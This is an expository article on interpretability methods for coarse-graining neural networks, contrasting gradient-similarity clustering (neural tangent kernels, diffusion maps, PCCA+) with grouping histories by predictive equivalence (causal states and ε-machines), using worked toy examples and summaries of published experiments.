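# Two ways to coarse-grain a neural network: grouping by similarity and grouping by predictive equivalence

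## What it means to coarse-grain a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Large networks hold billions of these numbers, too many to follow individually, so researchers who want to understand how a network works look for a description with fewer variables. Coarse-graining means replacing many fine-grained variables or values with fewer by treating some of them as the same. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the position of every molecule.

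Temperature summarises the motion of many molecules in one number, but nobody has yet found a comparable quantity for a neural network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to divide a network into parts. They report that single neurons, the obvious choice, are unsatisfactory because they often respond to several unrelated things. Anyone interpreting a network therefore has to decide what to treat as the same. One approach groups things that are alike inside the network. Another groups states of the network that lead to the same behaviour, whether or not they look alike. The two approaches can produce different groupings even in a network with four weights.

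### Weights, activations and gradients

Take a network with one input, *x*, two neurons and one output, *y*:

$$y = 1\cdot\max(0,\,2x) + 3\cdot\max(0,\,-1x)$$

The numbers 2, −1, 1 and 3 are its weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay put whatever the input. The activations are the values that the two neurons take on a particular input. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the output would change if someone nudged that weight; training uses gradients to decide which way to move the weights. For three inputs, with the weights in the order 2, −1, 1, 3, the values are:

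| Input | Activations | Output | Gradient of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (6, 0) | 6 | (3, 0, 6, 0) |
| 4 | (8, 0) | 8 | (4, 0, 8, 0) |
| −2 | (0, 2) | 6 | (0, −6, 0, 2) |

The gradients for 3 and 4 point in the same direction, so a small training step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. The gradients for 3 and −2 do not overlap. Grouping by gradient therefore puts 3 with 4, while grouping by output puts it with −2.

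A component is a part of the network that persists across inputs, such as a weight or a neuron. A state is the network's condition at one moment, such as the activation vector (6, 0). The two are easy to confuse because people use "neuron" for both the part and its current value. Similarity-based grouping can sort either components or states, whereas computation-based grouping sorts states, so when the two methods seem to disagree, it may only be because they sorted different things.

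### Circuits and ablation

Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their main components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and blocks of neurons, which transform the information at each position. A circuit is a set of these components that carries out an identifiable function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components (or the features they represent) as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Their running example is the induction circuit. Given the text A B C A B, one head marks each position with the token before it, and a later head uses the marks to find that C followed the earlier B.

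Definitions of a circuit differ in how much of the model's behaviour it must reproduce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires a circuit to fully reproduce the model's input-output behaviour on its own, while other researchers require only a large share of the model's performance on one task.

Ablation means disabling components to see what changes. In the small network, setting the first neuron to zero reduces the output on 3 from 6 to 0 and leaves the output on −2 at 6. The replacement value need not be zero, and the choice affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares zero ablation with mean ablation, which fixes an activation at its average over a set of inputs. The first neuron's average over the inputs 3 and −2 is 3. Fixing it at that value changes the output on 3 to 3 and raises the output on −2 to 9, which zero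 ablation had left unchanged. Barez and colleagues also advise comparing the damage with that from ablating the same number of randomly chosen components, since almost any large cut does some harm.

Interventions of this kind separate causal claims about a network from descriptions of it, and a grouping starts out as a description. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use, and only the narrowest requires a causal claim.

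### Deciding what counts as the same

The mathematical form of such a decision is an equivalence relation: a rule for "same" under which everything is the same as itself, sameness runs both ways, and if *a* is the same as *b* and *b* the same as *c*, then *a* is the same as *c*. A rule like this cuts a collection into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out, which mathematicians call a partition. Any map from fine descriptions to coarse ones produces one. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) writes it as a map Π from physical states to abstract states, with

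$$x \sim x' \iff \Pi(x) = \Pi(x').$$

Π merges the inputs 3 and −2 if it returns the small network's output, and merges 3 and 4 if it returns which neuron is active.

A network can be simplified without merging anything. Jenner (2022), in *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, contrasts keeping part of a network and explaining it exactly (a subset) with describing the whole network roughly (a quotient, the set of classes defined by an equivalence relation). For a book, a chapter would be a subset of the text and a summary would be more like a quotient. Jenner classifies most circuit research as the subset kind.

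The contrast blurs once components and states are both in view. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, record only whether each neuron in a layer is positive or negative, then keep some neurons and discard the others. Patterns that differ only in the discarded neurons become indistinguishable, so choosing a subset of components has imposed a partition on the states. To measure the loss, they spread the probability of each merged class evenly over its members and compute how far the result lies from the original distribution:

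$$S = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi)\,\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}$$

Here *p* is the original probability of a pattern φ and *p̄* is the evened-out probability. Suppose two neurons are both positive 40% of the time, both negative 40%, and in each of the two mixed patterns 10%. Dropping either neuron evens out the probabilities to 25% per pattern, a loss of about 0.19 nats. The score uses no labels or gradients. Still, on a synthetic classification task and on images of handwritten digits, keeping the neurons chosen by this score preserved performance better than keeping random sets of the same size, most clearly when few neurons remained. This is modest evidence that a layer's statistics carry some information about which neurons matter for performance.

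A partition puts every item in exactly one class. A soft grouping instead gives each item a membership in every group, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, with each item's memberships summing to 1. A weight that mostly serves one circuit and sometimes another might have memberships of 0.7 and 0.3. The interpreter loses the equivalence relation, and so can't simply say whether two items are the same unless someone rounds the numbers.

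Many partitions are useless. Jenner's later post, *Research agenda* (2023), proposes a consistency test for abstractions of a computation: running one step and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying and then running a simplified step. For a counter that goes up by three each time, keeping only the last digit passes, because the last digit now determines the last digit next time. Keeping only the first digit fails, because 13 and 18 both begin with 1 but their successors, 16 and 21, begin with different digits. Two trivial abstractions also pass, the one that keeps everything and the one that keeps nothing, so Jenner adds that a good abstraction should be small and should help to predict something one cares about. The second requirement depends on a purpose, which cannot be found by studying the network alone.

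### Markov chains

Both ways of grouping lean on the Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on where it is now and not on how it got there. A printer that either works or is out of order makes a two-state chain if, each hour, a working printer fails with probability 0.1 and a failed one recovers with probability 0.2:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

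The rows stand for the present state and the columns for the next state, with "working" listed first in both. A printer that is working now will be working in an hour with probability 0.9 and in two hours with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. In the long run, it works two thirds of the time.

In computation-based grouping, the chain usually describes something that unfolds in time, such as a text arriving token by token. In similarity-based grouping, the analyst typically invents the chain by imagining a walker that hops between components or inputs, more often between similar ones. The walker's steps are not steps of the network's computation, so any "slow" or "fast" structure found this way describes the imagined walk.

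### Alike and interchangeable

Whether two things belong in the same group depends on the purpose of the grouping. Suppose two keys from the same locksmith differ by a single notch, and only one opens the front door. A keypad code also opens it. For getting through the front door, the right key and the code are interchangeable, even though the two keys look much more alike. For guessing which locksmith made the keys, the two keys belong together. If the purpose is to open a back door that has no keypad, the right key and the code are no longer interchangeable.

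Grouping by similarity also needs a further procedure to decide where one group ends, because similarity within a tolerance is not an equivalence relation. If keys count as similar when they differ by at most one notch, a first key can be similar to a second and the second to a third, while the first and third differ by two notches. Leading to exactly the same probabilities for a specified future, by contrast, is an equivalence relation. This advantage shrinks in practice because probabilities estimated from data are never exactly equal, and "nearly the same future" has the same problem as "nearly the same key".

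Something close to the key and the code turns up in real networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models a copying task (after A B C D … A B C, predict D) and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. An automated method extracted 75 circuits. Edges found with one frequency band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This suggests that a model handles rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, even though the circuits' edges differed with token frequency. Similarity here means overlap of edges, not of gradients, and the test could have missed very small differences or differences inside a component. But the same procedure did detect two mechanisms in small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues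 had trained to follow two different rules.

### Where the fork comes from

A 2026 blog post introduced the labels "Axis A" for grouping by similarity and "Axis B" for grouping by computation. The post is exploratory and proposes procedures without reporting experiments, and its author wrote it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For grouping by similarity, it uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of how much the gradients on different inputs agree. For grouping by computation, it borrows the concept of causal states, which are classes of histories that predict the same future.

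Both ways of grouping are much older than their labels. By 2000, applied mathematicians were using random walks to sort the shapes of molecules into long-lived groups, and in 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young were grouping histories by what they predict. Computer science has a related idea called bisimulation, a standard for when two machines count as equivalent step by step. Jenner lists it among the precursors of his agenda. The post adds the proposal to treat grouping by similarity and grouping by predictive equivalence as alternatives for the same job, and to use closely related numerical methods for both.

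It does so in response to a research agenda that Greenspan, Berman and colleagues set out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). They model the agenda on renormalisation, in which physicists remove fine detail from a theory, adjust what remains so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements, and repeat. They expect at best a rich analogy between neural networks and the physics, not a strict fit. They draw three requirements for any interpretability method from this analogy.

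A coarse-graining should find natural scales, meaning levels of detail at which the network itself organises information. Many current tools impose a level instead. Greenspan and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a number of features chosen by the analyst. When the analyst raises that number, a single "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. That split does not by itself show whether the network represents scientists as a group or as individuals.

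The method should also define relevance relative to scale. A feature can matter for one behaviour but not for another, or at a fine resolution but not at a coarse one, so relevance always depends on what is being measured and how much error is acceptable.

Greenspan and colleagues also want a test of when fine detail can safely be ignored, which they call separation of scales. Ideally, it would guarantee that disturbances confined to the discarded detail change a chosen measurement by no more than a stated amount. They would accept a diagnostic where no guarantee is available, and they expect rigorous versions in toy models first. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, a term from physics for quantities that shrink during coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. For a safety researcher looking for rare and harmful conduct, missing such features is probably the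 most worrying way for a coarse description to fail.

None of these demands settles what "the same" should mean. Greenspan and colleagues survey kernels, which measure similarity, and also point to work on causal states. Their idea of relevance seems closer to predictive equivalence because it is tied to measured behaviour, but several of their candidate scales come from the spectra of kernels. The blog post starts with kernels. It turns gradient similarity into a random walk, whose eigenvalues measure how slowly its different patterns fade, and looks for a gap in those eigenvalues to determine the number of groups.

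## The case for grouping by similarity

Researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a behaviour, such as copying a repeated sequence, and then looking for the components that produce it. This finds circuits only for behaviours that someone thought to look for. Grouping by similarity doesn't require choosing a behaviour first. An analyst runs the network on varied inputs, records how strongly the output depends on each weight, and groups the inputs or the weights by those records without knowing what any of them is for. The method can group components directly, and it offers a way to find the number of groups from the data instead of fixing it beforehand.

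The blog post on Fruit of Preterition that introduced the two "axes" combines these advantages in one procedure, which builds a random walk from gradients and uses it to form groups.

### Two kernels from one table of gradients

The gradients of the small network from the previous section form a table with one row per input (3, 4 and −2) and one column per weight. This table is the Jacobian, *J*:

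$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&6&0\\4&0&8&0\\0&-6&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

To compare two rows, multiply their matching entries and add up the results, which gives their inner product. Doing this for every pair of rows gives *JJ*ᵀ, and doing it for every pair of columns gives *J*ᵀ*J*:

$$JJ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}45&60&0\\60&80&0\\0&0&40\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}25&0&50&0\\0&36&0&-12\\50&0&100&0\\0&-12&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

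The first matrix is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. Its entries predict how training on one input affects the output on another. If a training step moves each weight by 0.001 times its gradient on the input 3, the output on 4 rises by about 0.001 × 60 = 0.06, and the output on −2 does not change.

The second matrix compares weights. Two weights have a large entry, positive or negative, if the output responds to both of them on the same inputs. Here the large entries pair the first weight with the third and the second with the fourth, and each pair consists of one neuron's weights. The Jacobian doesn't record which weight belongs to which neuron, so the gradients alone were enough to recover the wiring.

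The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If *u* is an eigenvector of *JJ*ᵀ with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, then

$$J^\top J\,(J^\top u)=J^\top(JJ^\top u)=\lambda\,(J^\top u),$$

so *J*ᵀ*u* is an eigenvector of *J*ᵀ*J* with the same eigenvalue. (It can't be the zero vector, because then λ*u* would be zero too.) The same argument works in the other direction. In the example both matrices have the eigenvalues 125 and 40, and the rest are zero. Multiplying by *J*ᵀ also translates between the two sides. It turns the input pattern (3, 4, 0) into the weight pattern (25, 0, 50, 0), which matches the inputs 3 and 4 with the weights of the first neuron. An interpreter can therefore describe the same structure by the inputs it concerns or by the weights behind it.

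Language models are less convenient because they have one output for every token in their vocabulary, so the analyst must pick an output or find a way to combine them. Storing the Jacobian also takes a lot of memory. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, estimates that 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights would need 40,000 gigabytes. Lin avoids storing the Jacobian by using Lanczos iteration, which finds the kernel's leading eigenvectors from products of the kernel with single vectors.

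### From a kernel to a random walk

The eigenvalues of the raw kernel depend on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. Suppose we add the input 100 to the example. Its gradient, (100, 0, 200, 0), points the same way as those for 3 and 4 but is much longer, so it raises the leading eigenvalue from 125 to 50,125 while the other stays at 40. The largest drop now comes after the first eigenvalue, as if there were one group, although the inputs still use two separate neurons.

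Dividing each inner product by the lengths of the two gradients removes this effect and gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. The cosine can also be negative. Because a probability can't be, the post on Fruit of Preterition suggests taking the absolute value, which means that two inputs that pull the same weights in opposite directions count as alike.

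The construction that turns such a table into a random walk is called diffusion maps, and it comes from the mathematicians Ronald Coifman and Stéphane Lafon. With *K* for the table of similarities and *q*ᵢ for the sum of row *i*, it has two steps:

$$K^{(\alpha)}_{ij}=\frac{K_{ij}}{q_i^{\alpha}\,q_j^{\alpha}},\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{K^{(\alpha)}_{ij}}{\sum_k K^{(\alpha)}_{ik}}$$

The first step optionally corrects for uneven sampling. With α = 1, a kind of input does not attract the walker merely because the analyst included many examples of it. With α = 0, there is no correction. The second step makes every row sum to 1, so *M*ᵢⱼ can serve as the probability of hopping from item *i* to item *j*.

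In the small network, a walker that starts on 3 or 4 never reaches −2. Real networks are rarely so tidy, since some weights matter for almost every input. Adding a bias, a constant term in the output, has the same effect here. Its gradient is 1 on every input, and it raises the cosine between 3 and −2 from 0 to 0.023. With α = 0, the walk between 3, 4 and −2 then has these probabilities, rounded to three decimals:

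$$M\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.494&0.494&0.011\\0.496&0.496&0.009\\0.022&0.017&0.961\end{pmatrix}$$

The walker moves freely between 3 and 4 but leaves the pair on only about 1% of its steps. It leaves −2 on about 4%. The sets {3, 4} and {−2} are both metastable, meaning that a random walk rarely leaves them.

### Counting the groups

If the groups had no links between them, each would contribute an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The walk would never cross between groups, so when every item in one group has the value 1 and all other items have the value 0, averaging over the next step would leave every value unchanged. With weak links, one of these eigenvalues stays at 1 and the others fall slightly below it. The remaining eigenvalues, which describe mixing inside the groups, are lower still. The drop between the two sets is the spectral gap, and the number of eigenvalues above it is the number of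 groups.

For the network with the bias, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.951 and 0.0003, so there are two groups. A pattern with eigenvalue λ has a timescale of −1/ln λ, the number of steps it takes to fade to about 37% of its strength. The difference between {3, 4} and {−2} takes 20 steps to fade this far, and the difference between 3 and 4 about an eighth of a step.

Row normalisation also helps in finding rare behaviour. In a raw kernel, larger groups of inputs produce larger eigenvalues, whereas in the walk every isolated group produces an eigenvalue of 1 whatever its size. Ten inputs that share an unusual mechanism therefore count as much as ten thousand that share a common one.

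The method for turning the eigenvectors into groups comes from chemistry. In *Robust Perron Cluster Analysis in Conformation Dynamics* (2003), Deuflhard and Weber looked for shapes that a molecule keeps for a long time before changing into another. Their slides, *Robust Perron Cluster Analysis (PCCA+) in Conformation Dynamics*, include spectra for two angles of rotation within a molecule. The leading eigenvalues are 1.00, 0.51 and 0.45 for one angle, which suggests a single group, and 1.00, 0.99 and 0.72 for the other, which suggests two. Deuflhard and Weber then split each part again to build a hierarchy.

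Greenspan and colleagues read gaps in the eigenvalues of a network's kernels as a sign that training has left the network with a limited resolution, so that it treats finer differences as noise. If they are right, the number of groups is a property of the network rather than a setting of the tool. They also expect different notions of scale to give different coarse-grainings of the same network, with no single correct one.

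However, many spectra have no clear gap. *Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states* (2013) calls this the main drawback of the whole family of methods, and adds that the eigenvectors become hard to compute reliably when many eigenvalues lie very close to 1. Fruit of Preterition counts a missing gap as useful information, since it is a sign that the analyst should not trust a coarse description. That defence holds only if the analyst then stops, and the software makes it easy to carry on. In *Coarse-graining with PCCA+*, a worked example for the standard library deeptime, the user types in the number of groups and the program returns that many. The number of groups also depends on the inputs, so an analyst who leaves out all arithmetic will not find a group for it.

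### Memberships and the simplex

Once the number of groups is settled, the analyst can use the leading eigenvectors to assign items to groups. If the groups are isolated, each of these eigenvectors has a constant value within each group. Using an item's values in the eigenvectors as its coordinates therefore puts all members of a group at the same point. The groups' points are the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

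Weak links spread each corner into a small cloud of points, and items tied to two groups fall between the corners. An early version of the method, PCCA, assigned items by the signs of their coordinates. The deeptime documentation explains that this is unstable for coordinates near zero, where a little noise flips the sign. PCCA+ instead looks for the corners and writes every item as a weighted mixture of them, and the weights are the item's memberships. *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics* (2008), which applies the method to recordings of brain activity, describes the search as fitting a simplex as closely as possible around the points.

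Deuflhard and Weber give an example with six states and three groups. The first eigenvector is always constant, so only two coordinates matter:

| State | Second eigenvector | Third eigenvector | Memberships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.02 | −0.55 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −1.52 | −0.62 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.23 | −0.66 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.91 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0, 0, 1 |

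States 1, 4 and 6 are the corners. State 2 lies a fifth of the way from state 1 to state 4: 0.8 × (−2.02) + 0.2 × 0.48 = −1.52, and the third eigenvector works out the same way. In matrix form, with the eigenvectors as the columns of *X*, the memberships are

$$\chi = XA,\qquad \chi_i(k)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k \chi_i(k)=1,$$

where χᵢ(*k*) is the membership of item *i* in group *k* and the matrix *A* encodes the position of the corners. Deuflhard and Weber prove that the solution is unique if, in addition, every group has at least one item with a membership of exactly 1. Real data with three or more groups seldom allow all of these conditions at once. The algorithm then gives up the last one and picks the *A* that scores best on some further criterion, for example how rarely the walker leaves the resulting groups.

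With two groups, no optimisation is needed. Donati (2024), in *Fuzzy clustering by PCCA+*, derives a closed-form solution, which is the second eigenvector, ψ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

$$\chi_i=\frac{\psi_i-\min\psi}{\max\psi-\min\psi}$$

If ψ runs from −1 to 1, an item with the value 0.4 has memberships of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula also exposes a trap. The most extreme items always receive memberships of exactly 0 and 1, even in a spectrum without any gap. A membership of 1 therefore makes an item the most typical of its group and is no evidence that the group exists. (What a membership of 0.7 means for a weight that serves two circuits is a harder question, and a later section takes it up.)

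The memberships also define a smaller Markov chain between the groups, which the analyst can group again. deeptime's example simulates a process that jumps between two clouds of points with a probability of 3% per step. The program divides the data into 50 small states, then groups these into two. The resulting two-state chain switches with probabilities of 3.8% and 2.8%. The documentation warns users to compute such numbers from the fractional memberships, not the rounded ones.

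### Alike in what respect

Nothing so far ties the procedure to whole gradients. It will accept any table of similarities, and different tables answer different questions.

The gradient for one layer's weights has two factors, which Fruit of Preterition separates into a forward and a backward kernel. The forward kernel compares how the layer's representation responds to the layer's weights, and so measures whether the network represents two inputs alike. The backward kernel compares how the output responds to the representation, and so measures whether two inputs use it in the same way. For an ordinary matrix of weights and a single output, the layer's share of the eNTK is a product:

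$$\Theta(x,x')=(a\cdot a')\,(b\cdot b')$$

Here *a* and *a*′ are the activations that enter the layer on the two inputs, and *b* and *b*′ are the gradients of the output with respect to the layer's immediate result. Two inputs have similar gradients only if *a* is similar to *a*′ and *b* is similar to *b*′.

In the small network (without the bias), the three versions disagree. The last layer adds up the two neurons. Its incoming activations are (6, 0) for the input 3, (8, 0) for 4 and (0, 2) for −2, so the forward kernel groups 3 with 4 and leaves −2 apart. The backward kernel groups all three together, because the output depends on the weighted sum in the same way for each. In the first layer, the backward kernel separates 3 from −2 instead. It gives 0 for the pair because different neurons pass the signal on, while the forward kernel compares the raw inputs and gives −6. The post offers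 a guess, without a test, that forward kernels suit features and the eNTK of a layer suits circuits.

Components can also be similar in when they are active. Measuring this co-activation takes little compute because it requires only forward passes, and researchers have used it to cluster attention heads. But two neurons that always fire together may still push the output in opposite directions, so co-activation doesn't show that components have similar effects.

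The neuron selection method of Mele and colleagues also uses activations, but it preserves an observer's ability to tell the layer's activation patterns apart rather than similarity. They tested it on "student" networks whose neurons imitate those of a smaller "teacher". When a ten-neuron student consisted of five exact copies of each of the teacher's two neurons, the method correctly kept one of each. When the student was trained, and so imitated its teacher only approximately, the method needed four neurons before it represented both teacher neurons equally. In a larger teacher-student pair, it needed 15 neurons, although five would have been enough. Mele and colleagues conclude that their score tracks statistical distinguishability and not functional equivalence. In one of their classification tasks, every reduced network would have performed near chance if they had not first readjusted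 its output bias. The method can therefore find a good summary of a layer's activity, but the summary includes variation that hardly matters for the output.

### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers were clustering gradients in language models well before the two axes had names. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to break a model's abilities down into separate skills. They took the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights excluding its embeddings, and chose 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They then clustered the tokens by the angles between these gradients. They assumed that predictions made by the same mechanism depend on the same weights.

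Many of the clusters made sense. Most contained cases with the same next token, and on inspection those cases usually shared a reason for that token too. This suggests that gradient similarity captured something more general than the answer. A cluster of numerical sequence continuations is better evidence, because the model had to predict different numbers by the same rule.

The experiment gives less support to the claim that the data determine the number of groups. Michaud and colleagues set the number to 400 by hand after trying many other values, and had no principled way to choose between them. They describe their method as "neither very principled nor scalable". They also assumed that each prediction relies on a single skill, which they thought was probably false because the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. Predictions that draw on several skills link the groups together,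 which is a reason to use fractional memberships and to expect smaller gaps. Because they sorted predictions, the result is a list of skills rather than circuits.

Lin asked whether a kernel's spectrum contains the right structure, and began with networks whose features researchers already knew. The first version of the paper includes toy models with 50 features, and their spectrum drops at the 50th eigenvalue, matching the number of features. But the spectrum also has one earlier drop, and an analyst who stopped there would have counted too few features.

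A harder test used addition on a clock with 29 hours, where 20 + 15 makes 6. Lin trained a network with one layer of 512 neurons on 70% of the 841 possible pairs (*a*, *b*). Networks like this one show grokking, which means that for a while they get every training example right and every new example wrong, then quite suddenly get the new ones right as well. This network did so between the 75th and 100th pass through the data. It arrives at a known solution, which represents numbers as waves, such as cos(2π*ka*/29), at 14 frequencies *k*. The first layer computes waves in *a* and in *b*, and the second combines them into waves in *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Each of these four families has 28 waves, a sine and a cosine for every frequency.

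The spectrum of the trained network's eNTK has two cliffs, each ending a block of 56 eigenvalues, the number in two families. To check that more than the counts matched, Lin measured how much the space spanned by each block's eigenvectors overlaps the space spanned by a family of waves, where 28 is a perfect match. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves in *a*, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves in *a* + *b*. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the value of about 1.9 expected by chance (56 × 28 / 841).

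The second block appears at grokking, when its eigenvalues jump. Its eigenvectors turn more gradually towards the waves in *a* + *b*, fastest around the moment when the network begins to generalise. This links the kernel to something the network learned. The first block is present before training. Lin traces it to a factor in the kernel that is zero for two pairs unless they share *a* or *b*, which follows from how the inputs are encoded. A clear gap in a trained network's spectrum can therefore reflect the data and architecture alone, so an analyst should compute the same spectrum for the untrained network before treating a gap as evidence of learning.

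Lin repeated the test on a one-layer transformer, which solves the same problem with only a few frequencies (two in the run that the paper describes). The five leading eigenvectors for the final layer's weights matched the waves in *a* + *b* at these two frequencies with a score of 3.97 out of 4. Lin had to analyse the layers separately because their eigenvalues differed by orders of magnitude, and the largest would have obscured the rest.

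These results show that the leading eigenvectors of a gradient kernel can span the features a network uses, without anyone supplying those features beforehand. They do not show that the procedure finds circuits. In a companion post on Fruit of Preterition, the same blogger proposes modular addition as a minimum standard, on the grounds that a clustering method that cannot separate the circuits for different frequencies is not ready for anything harder. Lin's gaps do not separate them. All 14 frequencies fall in one block, and in the transformer the five leading eigenvectors mix both frequencies. The features are also unsuited to grouping inputs, because a wave takes a value on every pair (*a*, *b*) and so does not divide the pairs into sets that a random walk would rarely leave. Lin analysed only the raw kernel and its eigenvectors, and the later steps, the random walk and PCCA+, remain untested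 on this problem.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Lin computed 25 eNTK eigenvectors for each of the 18 layers of Gemma-3-270M, a small model from Google, on 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. Lin then tested whether any eigenvector could be used to predict, for instance, that the next word would be a noun. Lin chose the best eigenvector for each grammatical property on half of the passages and scored it on the other half, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For nouns, the best eigenvector scored 0.994, compared with 0.964 for the best direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The eNTK scored higher on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person.

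This is a real advantage over a simple baseline, although grammar is an easy target and the number 25 was chosen because of budget, not because of a gap. The main difficulty with large language models is that nobody has a complete list of their features. Lin had such a list for modular addition and could compare every eigenvector in a block with it. In a language model, an eigenvector that matches "noun" confirms a feature the analyst could already name, but one that matches no known feature could be a new feature or an accident of the sample. The known cases make a new feature more plausible but don't settle the question. Lin also didn't test whether changing something inside the networks would change their behaviour, and describes the results as correlational.

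There is also no theorem showing that the eNTK should find features in these networks. The tangent kernel comes from a theory of very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. In that limit, the kernel stays fixed and determines what the network learns. The networks in these experiments are outside that limit, as Lin stresses, so using the eNTK to find features is a conjecture inspired by the theory and has to be judged by its results.

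### A walk that the network never takes

A more basic objection is that the random walk on a gradient kernel doesn't describe a real process. The molecules that Deuflhard and Weber studied do move from shape to shape. *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics* (2026) credits PCCA+ with an advantage over generic clustering because the transition probabilities contain information about the dynamics, so the groups respect the slow timescales of the process. A gradient kernel contains no transition probabilities. *Fruit of Preterition* acknowledges this and calls the walk "a modeling choice".

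The best reply is that the groups do not depend on taking the walk literally. With α = 0, the long-run chance that a walker in a set *S* leaves it on the next step is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S,\;j\notin S}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in S,\;\text{all }j}K_{ij}}.$$

This is the fraction of the set's total similarity that crosses its boundary, and the formula doesn't involve time. A metastable set is just one whose members have much in common with each other and little with anything else, and the walk is a convenient way to compute this. Deuflhard and Weber's slides list gene expression data among the applications of PCCA+, and *Clustering by using a simplex structure* treats clustering in general as mapping data into a simplex, with molecular dynamics as one use.

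The reply works, but it means the walk doesn't provide the separation of scales that Greenspan and colleagues want. If the walk is only a calculation, a large gap between its timescales doesn't limit how much the discarded detail can affect the output. A spectral gap on its own shows only that the similarities fall into blocks.

A defender can also point out that the eNTK describes a real process, training, at least until the weights have moved far enough to change the kernel. For squared error and small steps, each training step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the kernel by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue. In the small network without the bias, with η = 0.001, the error shared by 3 and 4 shrinks by 12.5% per step and the error on −2 by 4%. But the walk does not imitate training. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues change fastest in training, whereas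 in the walk they fade most slowly. Normalising the rows to get the walk also changes the eigenvalues. The connection to training therefore makes gradients a better-motivated measure of similarity than most, but it does not make the walk a real process.

Finding groups that reflect what a network does over time requires starting from an operator that already describes change. The post on Fruit of Preterition lists three candidates: the map from one layer to the next, the random steps of training, and the map from a sequence's past to its future. The third leads from grouping by similarity to grouping by predictive equivalence.

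## The case for grouping by predictive equivalence

Predicting a process requires remembering some of its past, but seldom all of it. Grouping by predictive equivalence separates two pasts only if they imply different probabilities for what happens next.

Suppose a source prints 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in pairs. After a 0 or a complete pair, it is equally likely to print a 0 or start a new pair. The histories 0111 and 01111 end in the same three symbols, but the first must be followed by a 1, while the second is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. The histories 01111 and 110 end in different symbols but give the same probabilities for what follows. To predict the source's output, an observer only needs to know whether a pair is unfinished.

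### Causal states and the ε-machine

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, turn this idea into a definition for any process that produces symbols from a countable set and whose statistics do not change over time. Two histories are equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after both:

$$\overleftarrow{s}\sim\overleftarrow{s}'\iff P(\overrightarrow{s}\mid\overleftarrow{s})=P(\overrightarrow{s}\mid\overleftarrow{s}')\quad\text{for every future }\overrightarrow{s}.$$

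The classes of this relation are the causal states. The source above has two, "complete" (an even number of 1s since the last 0) and "open" (an odd number). A history without any 0 would not determine the state, but it has probability zero.

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-machine. It has one matrix for each symbol. With "complete" listed before "open", the matrices for 0 and 1 are

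$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1/2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1/2 in the second matrix means that a source in the state "complete" prints a 1 and moves to "open" half the time. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, so an observer who has identified the state once never loses track of it. The causal states form a Markov chain, but the symbols do not, because a run of 1s can have any length and no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell whether the run's length is even or odd.

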